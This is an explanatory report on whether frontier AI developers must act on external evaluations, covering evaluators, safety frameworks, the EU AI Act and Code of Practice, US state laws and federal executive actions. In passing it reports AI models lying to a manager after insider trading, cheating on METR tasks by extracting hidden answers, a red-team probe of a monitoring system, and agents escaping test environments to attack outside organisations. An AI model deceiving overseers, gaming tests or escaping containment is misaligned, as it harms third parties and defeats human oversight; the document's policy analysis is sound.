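# Are AI developers obliged to follow external evaluations, and does competition make them less willing?

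## What is an external evaluation, and what would it mean to follow one?

An external evaluation is a test or review of an AI model, or of a developer's safety practices, by a body outside the company. Developers are the companies that train and release frontier models, the general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones available at the time; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Outside testing of these models began in earnest in 2023, and several governments now run institutes to do it. The testers sometimes report serious problems. Whether a developer must then act depends partly on the law and partly on promises and political pressure. Competition also matters, because a company that delays a model to fix it may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. "Following" an evaluation has to be defined first, however, because it can mean several different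 things, and a developer can do one of them while refusing the rest.

### Who tests, what they test, and when

Two government bodies conduct much of the external evaluation of AI models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of Britain's science and technology department. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards weakened or removed so that its staff can test the model's underlying capabilities. An international network of such institutes has ten members, including Kenya and South Korea (UK AISI, 2026).

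The best-known evaluator outside government is METR, a non-profit funded by donations that takes no payment for its evaluations. Apollo Research studies, among other things, whether AI agents deceive the people they work for. Some evaluators are commercial contractors. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named the British and American institutes, METR, Apollo Research and a company called Pattern Labs as its outside testers. Academics often supply the tests that evaluators use. In 2024, for example, the American institute measured hacking ability with Cybench, a set of 40 challenges that Stanford researchers had put together.

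These bodies look for different things. Some tests measure dangerous capabilities, such as finding an exploitable flaw in software or troubleshooting a biological protocol. Others concern what a model tends to do when nobody has told it to misbehave. Apollo Research built a simulated company, put a model in charge of its share portfolio, told it that insider trading was illegal, and then let it have an insider tip while the company was in trouble. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time and frequently lied to its manager about it, as UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) recounts. UK AISI and the firm Faculty AI meanwhile tested safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests, and found that users could break them immediately with basic prompting. (Those were the models of 2023.)

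An evaluator can also examine the company. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reserves the word "audit" for a broader exercise of this kind, in which outsiders with deep access to non-public information check a developer's safety claims and judge its systems and practices against standards.

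Most of the argument about external evaluators concerns tests before release, but evaluators also test models at other times. METR's list of its own evaluations, in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, includes several of Chinese models that it examined without the companies' involvement. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, argues for testing at intervals, including when a model in training overtakes the previous best, when a developer connects it to new tools such as web search, and when outsiders discover a better way to draw out its abilities. Brundage and colleagues also want audits to cover models used only inside the company that made them, since these can cause harm without ever reaching a customer. An evaluator testing such a model could not sensibly ask the developer to delay its release, because it has no launch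 date.

### The developer's own rules

Most leading developers have a safety framework, a published policy on which risks the company tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such a policy, nine of which included conditions for halting a model's deployment. The frameworks usually set thresholds. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the "High" threshold if its capabilities significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, where the model would create a new kind of threat, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. Anthropic describes its equivalent, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as voluntary.

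A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report the model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the company's evaluations before deployment, starting with those its own policy calls for. The public often learns of outside findings through system cards. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it reports them there "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to judge what is relevant.

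Developers make the release decision internally. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can approve or reject, and a board committee oversees the process. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, which set out its reasoning on whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must approve the report if the decision to go ahead rests partly on a marginal risk assessment (roughly, how much danger the model adds to what other companies' models already pose). Neither procedure gives an external evaluator a vote. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the developers' trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, likewise states that outside assessments can complement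 internal governance but do not replace it, and that the developer judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Four duties

So what might a developer owe an evaluator, or owe the public on account of one? There are four candidates.

A duty of access obliges a developer to let an evaluator test its model. The developer meets this duty by giving the evaluator a working model for long enough, whatever the evaluator later finds. Britain has no such general duty, and testing there was still voluntary in August 2026, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

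A duty of disclosure requires a developer to publish, or tell a regulator, whether outsiders tested its model and what they found. The developer could satisfy it by reporting very bad results, or by reporting that no outsider had tested the model.

A duty of response requires a company to answer a finding, either by fixing the problem or by stating a reason for not fixing it. Someone at the company has to think about the problem and leave a record of doing so, but the company still decides what to do.

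A duty of compliance is an obligation to do what the evaluation calls for, such as delaying or withdrawing the model. It is the only one of the four that takes all or part of the decision away from the developer, and it is what most people mean when they ask whether a company is obliged to follow an evaluation.

The answer can therefore be yes for one duty, partly for another and no for a third, even for the same company at the same time. Each duty might rest on a statute, a contract, a public promise or only the risk of a minister's displeasure, and having one duty does not imply having the next. The duties are easy to confuse. For example, when a company is reported to have "agreed to government testing", it has agreed to give access. Readers may conclude that the government can stop the release, but that is a claim about compliance and needs separate evidence.

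### One finding, followed through

Suppose a developer plans to release a model that is good at breaking into computer networks, and has fitted it with a filter that blocks requests for working attack code. Seventeen days before launch, the developer gives an evaluator ten days of access. On the eighth day, a tester discovers that the filter usually misses a request that has been split into innocent-looking pieces. With a week left before launch, the evaluator reports the failure and recommends that the developer repair the filter and let the evaluator test it again before release.

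Ten days is realistic. UK AISI has described three tiers of testing. Light automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checking and reporting. Standard tests, which include some manual work by experts, take one to two weeks. The deepest tests can take several weeks. Our evaluator has done something like a standard test, and a proper retest might well take all of the remaining week.

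The developer has roughly six options.

| What the developer does | Duty of response | Duty of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs the filter and has it retested | Meets it | Meets it |
| Repairs the filter, releases without a retest | Meets it | Breaches it, having done half of what the report asked |
| Releases on schedule and monitors use for abuse | Meets it only with a stated reason why monitoring is enough | Breaches it |
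| Disputes the result and releases | Meets it, if it gives reasons | Breaches it |
| Delays the release | Delay alone does not meet it | Meets it only if the repair and retest happen in the meantime |
| Ignores the report | Breaches it | Breaches it |

The table omits access and disclosure because none of the six choices determines them. The developer gave access at the start, though a retest would need more, and disclosure depends on what goes into the system card. A developer could therefore ignore the finding and still satisfy disclosure by publishing it in full on launch day. Another could fully satisfy response and compliance by repairing the filter and passing the retest, but breach disclosure by never mentioning the episode.

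The second row is less harmless than it looks, because a hurried repair may block the trick that the tester reported but leave similar ones working, and without a retest neither side will know. A developer may also have good reason to dispute a result. When US AISI and UK AISI (2024) jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release, their version lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public one and had trouble using software tools. They warned that an updated version might give different results. In our case, the developer might truthfully reply that it intends to ship a different filter from the one the evaluator broke. A duty of response allows for that reply, but a duty of compliance does not unless it includes a right of appeal, and so it is only as good as the evaluator's judgement.

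### From a score to an instruction

The report in this example ends with a recommendation. Real evaluations seldom include one and mostly report measurements. Without the recommendation, there would be nothing to comply with, and the right-hand column of the table would be empty.

The o1 evaluation is typical. US AISI found that o1 solved 45% of the Cybench challenges when given ten attempts at each, while the best comparison model solved 35%. On UK AISI's own challenges at "technical non-expert" level, o1 solved 79% and the best comparison model solved 90%. These figures do not show whether OpenAI should have released o1, and both institutes stated that readers should not take the results as an indication that the model was "safe or appropriate for release". UK AISI had already written in February 2024 that it does not aim to designate any system as safe, is not a regulator, and is not responsible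 for the release decisions of the companies it tests. Later that year it added that the science was too young for evaluations to serve as certification.

Some of this is institutional caution, but there are good reasons for it. A test can show that a safeguard fails, but not that it would stop every attack. How dangerous a capability is depends on who wants to use it and how well their targets can defend themselves, and the evaluator has usually measured neither. A release decision also depends on benefits, which the test doesn't measure.

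Even the measurement can be unreliable. METR (2026) tried to estimate how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% chance of success, measuring a task's length by the time a skilled person would need. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if those attempts counted as failures, more than 270 if they counted as successes, and 71, with an enormous margin of error, if they were excluded. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. But with the help of other test scores from OpenAI and the general trend in AI capabilities, it still concluded that it did not believe the model met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. This came closer to a verdict than the o1 report did, but the threshold was OpenAI's, and METR cautioned that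 the public should not treat the exercise as "robust formal oversight".

A duty to comply therefore requires somebody to turn results into instructions, preferably before the results come in. In UK AISI's sketch of how this might work, someone identifies the capabilities that would lead to unacceptable outcomes, decides in advance which test results would count as reaching them, and attaches an action to each. The developer can do this itself in a safety framework, but then complying with the evaluation means complying with its own policy, which it can rewrite. (Anthropic's framework has gone through nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026.) A legislature or regulator could do it instead, or authorise the evaluator to do it. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the relevant frontier developers, and to decide which of them must argue that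 their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough.

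## What do the laws in force require?

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may now evaluate a frontier model, request that the developer reduce any risks it finds or withdraw the model from sale, and fine a developer that refuses. The Act does not oblige developers to follow recommendations from outside evaluators such as METR or Apollo Research, even if they find the same faults. California's and New York's laws mainly require developers to publish information. No US federal statute requires developers to submit to outside testing or act on the results.

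### What the AI Act requires of every frontier developer

The Act's strictest rules apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Roughly, these are models so capable that their failure or misuse could do serious damage across the EU, for example to public health or security. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice on safety assumed that these rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models. According to the Future of Life Institute's overview of the Act's enforcement, the rules apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.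 Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

Article 55, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces with notes, gives the developer four duties. It must evaluate its model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models), and keep the model and its hardware secure. None of the four duties mentions an outside evaluator. Recital 114, in the Act's explanatory preamble, does mention external testing, but only as an option for adversarial testing, "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". Under Article 55 alone, a developer could therefore do all of its testing with its own staff.

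The duty to mitigate covers systemic risks no matter who discovers them, so an outsider's finding can still oblige a developer to act. If METR told a developer that its model could break into the control systems of power grids, the developer would have to assess that risk and, if it was real, reduce it. If the developer did nothing, the Commission could treat that as an infringement, and the developer would have trouble claiming it didn't know about the risk. The developer therefore has a sort of duty to respond, but because of the risk, not because METR asked. It wouldn't have to write back to METR, and it could choose a different remedy from the one METR proposed. Article 55 doesn't require a developer to act on a finding that falls well short of a systemic risk, such as that a model often gives bad tax advice.

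### When the Commission does the testing

Under Article 92, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself if the documents it has obtained from the developer are not enough to establish whether the developer is complying with the Act, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. A warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, most of whom work in academia, can prompt an investigation of a risk. A simple majority of the panel must support the warning, and the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers.

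The Commission may request access to the model, including its source code, and the developer cannot refuse. It may also appoint independent experts to evaluate the model on its behalf. An outside evaluator can benefit from this power only by working for the Commission, which decides whether to test, whom to appoint and what access to demand.

In July 2026 the European Commission set out the detailed rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which took effect on 10 August. The Commission may demand much deeper access than most evaluators are used to, including the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves), the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while someone is using it. It may also demand every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. It may set minimum technical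 standards, such as how fast the model responds, and make the developer switch off any logging that would show what the testers were doing.

Under the regulation, the developer must ensure that no technical or other constraint will "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". Some of the regulation's requirements resemble evaluators' past complaints, such as o1's trouble with software tools.

The regulation also requires the Commission to consider an expert's independence before appointing them. It must look at any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with a developer, and at the expert's contracts over at least the previous 12 months with the developer under evaluation or any other. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. If it did, the rule would probably exclude many qualified people, since those who know how to test frontier models have often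 learned by testing them for developers. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the pool of qualified evaluators as even thinner than the AI Office's own small team. The developer may object to an expert but has no veto. The Commission may dismiss the expert if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the Act's criteria.

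### From a finding to a recall

After a bad result, Article 93 lets the Commission request three types of measure "where necessary and appropriate". It can ask the developer to take steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as technical documentation and a developer's representative in the EU. It can also ask the developer to mitigate a systemic risk, or to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

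The Commission can request mitigation only after its own evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. A report by METR, however alarming, does not meet this condition, although it might persuade the Commission to start an evaluation. If the Commission appointed METR's staff as experts to carry out that evaluation, their results could meet the condition.

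The text sets no such precondition for withdrawal or recall, even though these measures are more drastic. On a literal reading, the Commission could request a recall without evaluating the model. It would still have to show that the recall was necessary and appropriate, and it is hard to see how it could do that without good technical evidence from some source.

The Act provides for fines on developers that fail to comply with a requested measure, so a "request" is in effect a duty to comply. The Future of Life Institute notes that Article 93 does not expressly state this duty, and traces it to the general duty to cooperate with the Commission in Article 53. A developer may be able to avoid a request through a "structured dialogue", which the AI Office may hold first. If the developer offers to mitigate a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and declare that it has no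 further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies often settle by promising to change their conduct.

In urgent cases, the Commission may also order interim measures against a developer before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. The urgency must come from a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also make a prima facie finding that the developer has infringed the Act.

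The interim power may be open to challenge, because it appears in the implementing regulation and not in Articles 92, 93 or 101 of the Act. The regulation is based on two provisions that authorise the Commission to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines. A developer that received an interim order just before a launch might well argue that a procedural regulation cannot create a power to stop a product. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model's availability and that the regulation only sets out how to do so quickly. If a court agreed with the developer, the Commission would lose its fastest means of stopping a release.

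### The price of refusing

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent, would exceed €9 billion.

Article 101 sets the same maximum fine, 3% of turnover or €15 million, on four grounds: infringing the Act's relevant provisions, failing to answer a request for information or answering it misleadingly, failing to comply with a measure under Article 93, and failing to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for refusing access and for failing to supply information. Those figures are not in Article 101 and may come from Article 99, which sets a maximum of that size for giving misleading information to national authorities.

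If the fine for refusing access were at most a third of the fine for breaking the substantive rules, a developer with something to hide might do better to refuse the Commission access and pay the smaller fine. A single maximum makes refusal much less attractive, though the Commission must still fit the actual fine to the gravity and duration of the infringement.

However, fines take time to impose. The European Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, send it preliminary findings, and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where these aren't enough.

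### What the Code of Practice adds

Many developers have accepted further duties by signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary and sets out one way to comply with the Act. The requirements for outside testing in its *Safety & Security Chapter* (Future of Life Institute online edition) go well beyond Article 55. Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to ensure that both their own staff and "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. The evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, good information security and, if they will see commercial secrets, a confidentiality agreement.

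Signatories must also give these evaluators adequate access, information and time. Where appropriate, this includes access to the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) and to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which is longer than all but the deepest tests that UK AISI has described.

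The first of two exemptions covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing model with respect to the risk in question. The existing model, called the safe reference model, must either have gone on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025 or have gone through the Code's full risk assessment. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on tests of general and risk-specific capability, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm, or know of any difference between the models that would make the new one materially more dangerous.

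This exemption seems sensible for a cheaper or smaller version of an existing product. A company's most capable model yet would rarely qualify. Nor could a company usually qualify by comparing its model with a rival's, since it needs enough visibility into the reference model's design and safeguards, and it will seldom have that if the rival keeps the model's weights secret. One weakness is that a reference model from before July 2025 need never have undergone an external evaluation, so the exemption could rest on a comparison with a model that no outsider had examined.

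The other exemption applies if the company looks for a qualified evaluator and fails to find one. It must have started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and it must account for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the model's risks are acceptable. If there are few qualified evaluators and many models to test, a company could search in good faith and find none. A company that wanted to avoid evaluation might offer terms that no good evaluator would accept.

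After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, again unless it counts as similarly safe. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally may not delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days.

The Code also requires fairly demanding disclosure. By the time a signatory places a model on the market, it must normally give the AI Office a Model Report that justifies the release. The report must include any available reports from the external evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. If no external evaluator took part, the signatory must show that one of the exemptions applied. It must also explain "whether and how input from independent external evaluators" informed its decision to release the model.

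That last requirement comes close to a duty to respond. A company that received a damning report and released the model anyway would have to tell the AI Office what part the report played in its decision. It could not easily leave the problem out, because in the same document it must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable. But the explanation goes to the AI Office, not the evaluator. The company need not publish it in full either, since the Code asks only for public summaries, and only as necessary.

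Developers have no corresponding duty to follow an external evaluation. Signatories promise to proceed with a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable, and otherwise to hold it back or withdraw it, as necessary. Each company sets and applies its own criteria for what is acceptable. An evaluator's report is evidence in that decision, much as it is under the developers' existing safety frameworks.

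### What signing changes

According to Christoph, the Code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and Meta is the most prominent developer that has not signed. The Commission says that most of the relevant companies have signed. Article 55 still binds Meta, which must demonstrate another adequate way of complying and can expect more requests for information. For signatories, the Commission has said that it will concentrate on checking whether they keep to the Code.

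Signing the Code does not create a legal presumption that a company is complying with the Act. An official European technical standard would create one for the obligations it covered. A signatory that skips external evaluation without qualifying for either exemption breaks a voluntary commitment, and the Act contains no fine for that alone. But the company also loses its simplest way of showing that it complies with Article 55, and it would have to persuade the Commission that its own tests were good enough. Under Article 101, the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. The Commission has yet to show whether a broken commitment would increase the fine, or whether a record of otherwise keeping to the Code would reduce it.

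In the earlier example, a developer learns a week before launch that its filter against hacking requests is faulty. Suppose it has signed the Code, intends to sell the model in the EU and cannot claim that the model is similarly safe to an older one. Ten days of testing already looks too short. The developer must generally send the AI Office the evaluator's report and its own reasons for launching by launch day. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, it may accept an interim report with the main justification and wait up to 15 business days for the rest.

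The AI Office would therefore probably learn of the problem at about the same time as the first customers. It could ask questions, start an evaluation and eventually request a better filter. If the scientific panel alerted the AI Office, the Office would have two weeks to decide what to do, and by then the model would have been on sale for at least a week. The Commission could intervene before launch only if someone told it about the problem early and it could establish both urgency and an apparent infringement.

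European law therefore gives regulators considerable power over a released model but, in practice, little over one due out next week. A developer that expects the Commission to read the evaluator's report may still prefer to fix the filter before release. This incentive is real, but it depends on how the developer expects the AI Office to act, and the AI Office has little track record to judge by.

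### The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The first cases are emerging. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent (a model that can act on a computer by itself) escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as reported by Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

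On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. But a Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). These cases started with incidents and not, as far as anyone has reported, with an evaluator's warning that the companies ignored, so they won't directly settle what a developer must do about an adverse evaluation.

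They may settle whether the Act applies at all before a model's release. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points to a similar exclusion in Article 2(8), on the Act's scope. Some lawyers argue that both incidents fall outside the law because they happened during testing. But the people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

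The text gives some support to both sides. The exemption is broadly worded, and testing a model before release is a very clear example of development. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use, and Recital 114 calls for evaluations "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". That wording would have very little effect if everything before release were exempt.

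One way to reconcile the two is to read the Act as excluding models that never reach the market, but making a developer that releases a model responsible for how it handled the risks while building it. On that reading, much depends on which models were involved and whether they were on sale in the EU, then or later. The exemption's wording would not cover a model already on the market in any case.

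The answer matters for external evaluation because much of it takes place before release. If the lawyers who favour a broad exemption are right, the Commission could not force a developer to open an unreleased model to its experts, however worried it was, and its strongest powers would apply only from release. Those powers might never apply to models that a company uses only internally. The signatories' voluntary commitments under the Code would remain, since the Code expressly covers the period before a model goes on the market.

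### California and New York

California's main law on frontier AI, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), took effect on 1 January 2026. Its most extensive duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company approaches using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. Catastrophic risks are risks of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

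When the company releases a new frontier model, SB 53 also requires it to publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". That extent can be zero, because the law does not require a company to hire an evaluator, give one access, or respond to an evaluator's findings. The disclosure it does require is limited, since a company could accurately state that two outside groups had tested its model without publishing either group's report in full.

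SB 53 does, however, make companies liable for breaking their own rules. A company that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The same penalty applies to a company that fails to publish a required document or makes a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue under the statute, so an evaluator whose findings a company ignored could complain but not sue.

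How much this requires depends on what the company has written. If its framework contains the sentence "We will not release a model until an external evaluator has confirmed that its safeguards work," releasing the model without that confirmation would breach California law. The company would have given itself a duty to comply with an evaluator. If the sentence instead reads "We will consider input from external evaluators where appropriate," it is hard to imagine what would count as a breach. The law therefore gives companies some reason to prefer vague promises to exact ones.

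A company can also change its framework. It must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. This rule prevents a company from hiding a dropped promise for long, but the company can still drop one shortly before a launch that would have broken it. Even when a breach is clear, the penalty for one violation cannot exceed 0.2% of annual revenue for any company subject to these duties. The EU's maximum is at least 3%.

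New York's RAISE Act goes little further in its final form. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That could have given outside findings considerable force, because a developer that released a model despite a serious warning would have had to defend its judgement that the risk was reasonable.

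The amendments to New York's law removed the prohibition. The law now mainly requires developers to publish a framework, follow it and report on new models, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must also report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. New York's law creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, but it gives outside evaluators no right of access and no power over a release.

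### Federal law and Britain

No US federal statute requires a developer to give an evaluator access, publish the evaluator's findings, respond to them or act on them. CAISI tests models under agreements with the developers, and the executive order on government review is not a statute. Bills to change this are pending.

Britain has no statutory duty either, and UK AISI still tests models by agreement with developers. The chairs of the Code of Practice's safety working groups cited UK AISI to the EU as a model for recruiting technical experts, while observing that it "does not even have regulation to enforce". The EU's AI Office has legal powers but is still short of the staff to use them.

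The table shows which of the four duties each law imposes. "No" means the law does not impose the duty, though a developer may have accepted it by agreement.

| Law | Access | Disclosure | Response | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, to the Commission and the experts it appoints | To the AI Office: serious incidents, and other information on request | Indirect: the developer must mitigate systemic risks, whoever finds them | With measures the Commission requests or orders, not with an evaluator's recommendations |
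| EU Code of Practice (signatories only) | Yes, to independent evaluators, with two exemptions before release | To the AI Office: evaluators' available reports, or the reason there were none | Partial: the developer must explain whether and how evaluators' input informed its decision | No; the developer judges whether the risk is acceptable |
| California, SB 53 | No | To the public: the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement | No | Only with the developer's own framework |
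| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | No | To the public, on broadly Californian lines | No | Only with the developer's own framework |
| US federal statute | No | No | No | No |
| UK statute | No | No | No | No |

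## Is government review in the United States voluntary in practice?

The executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 calls the government's review of new AI models voluntary. Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign user of its two newest models, and Anthropic then withdrew them from everyone. Two weeks after that, OpenAI held back a release at the White House's request. A developer may still lawfully decline to have a model tested, but declining is much harder once a senior official wants a release stopped.

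### The May agreements and the cancelled signing

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first testing agreements in August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The new agreements provide for tests before and after release, sometimes in classified settings, and NIST expected them to lead to "voluntary product improvements".

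The public may never learn the results of these tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Rozen, Acharya and Shakil of Reuters report that the details of the May agreements later disappeared from the Commerce Department's website.

By May, the White House wanted something broader. Anthropic had announced in April that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. Some officials favoured a system that would give the government first access to new models but no power to block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). A draft executive order would have created roughly such a system. On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to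 watch Trump sign it the following afternoon. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the executives were already in the air.

*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) traces the cancellation to a call that morning from David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly warned that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing regime, slow American developers down and let China take the lead. Trump then told reporters he thought the order "gets in the way" of America's lead over China.

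The worry about delay had some basis. Under the plan Srivastava described for Reuters, companies could have shared models with the government up to 90 days before launch, and a company that took part would have shipped later than a rival that didn't. It was also unclear whether CAISI had enough staff for the reviews. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute noted that developers had recently released six models within three months, all of which might have been waiting for review at the same time.

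Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the gain in security was worth these costs. They also doubted that cancelling the order would keep the government out of release decisions. They argued that officials would still seek access, but through back channels and on terms set case by case. The former White House adviser Dean Ball had called this alternative "opaque and essentially lawless". Trump signed a version of the order twelve days later, on 2 June, but officials still dealt with developers case by case afterwards.

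### How Executive Order 14409 works

Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to produce a voluntary framework and a classified benchmark that measures a model's ability to carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The threshold depends only on cyber ability, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at breaking into networks would not be covered. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer might learn that its model is covered without learning exactly why.

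Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, and they can jointly choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early. The Congressional Research Service gives critical infrastructure companies as an example.

The 30 days end when the model is released to those partners, not when it launches publicly. If a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September, two months before the public. The order does not limit how long the partners can have the model before the public does.

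The order also doesn't say what happens if the testers find something alarming. It doesn't require the developer to fix the problem, explain itself or delay the release, so on its face it is weaker than Sacks feared. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* reports that Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the congressional AI caucus, complained that companies could still release powerful models "without undergoing meaningful evaluation or review".

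Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. It does not ban licensing, so an agency can still demand a licence if another law allows it, and section 5(a) expressly preserves the authority that agencies have by law. Under section 5(c), the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer that officials had pressured into a delay couldn't sue them for breaking the order.

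### Export controls on Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5, the version for general use, had strong safeguards against hacking requests, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and the company's own teams had already spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved Fable 5's release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

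At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and faced "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it disobeyed. The restriction applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees and, as written, would also have shut out British testers at UK AISI. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

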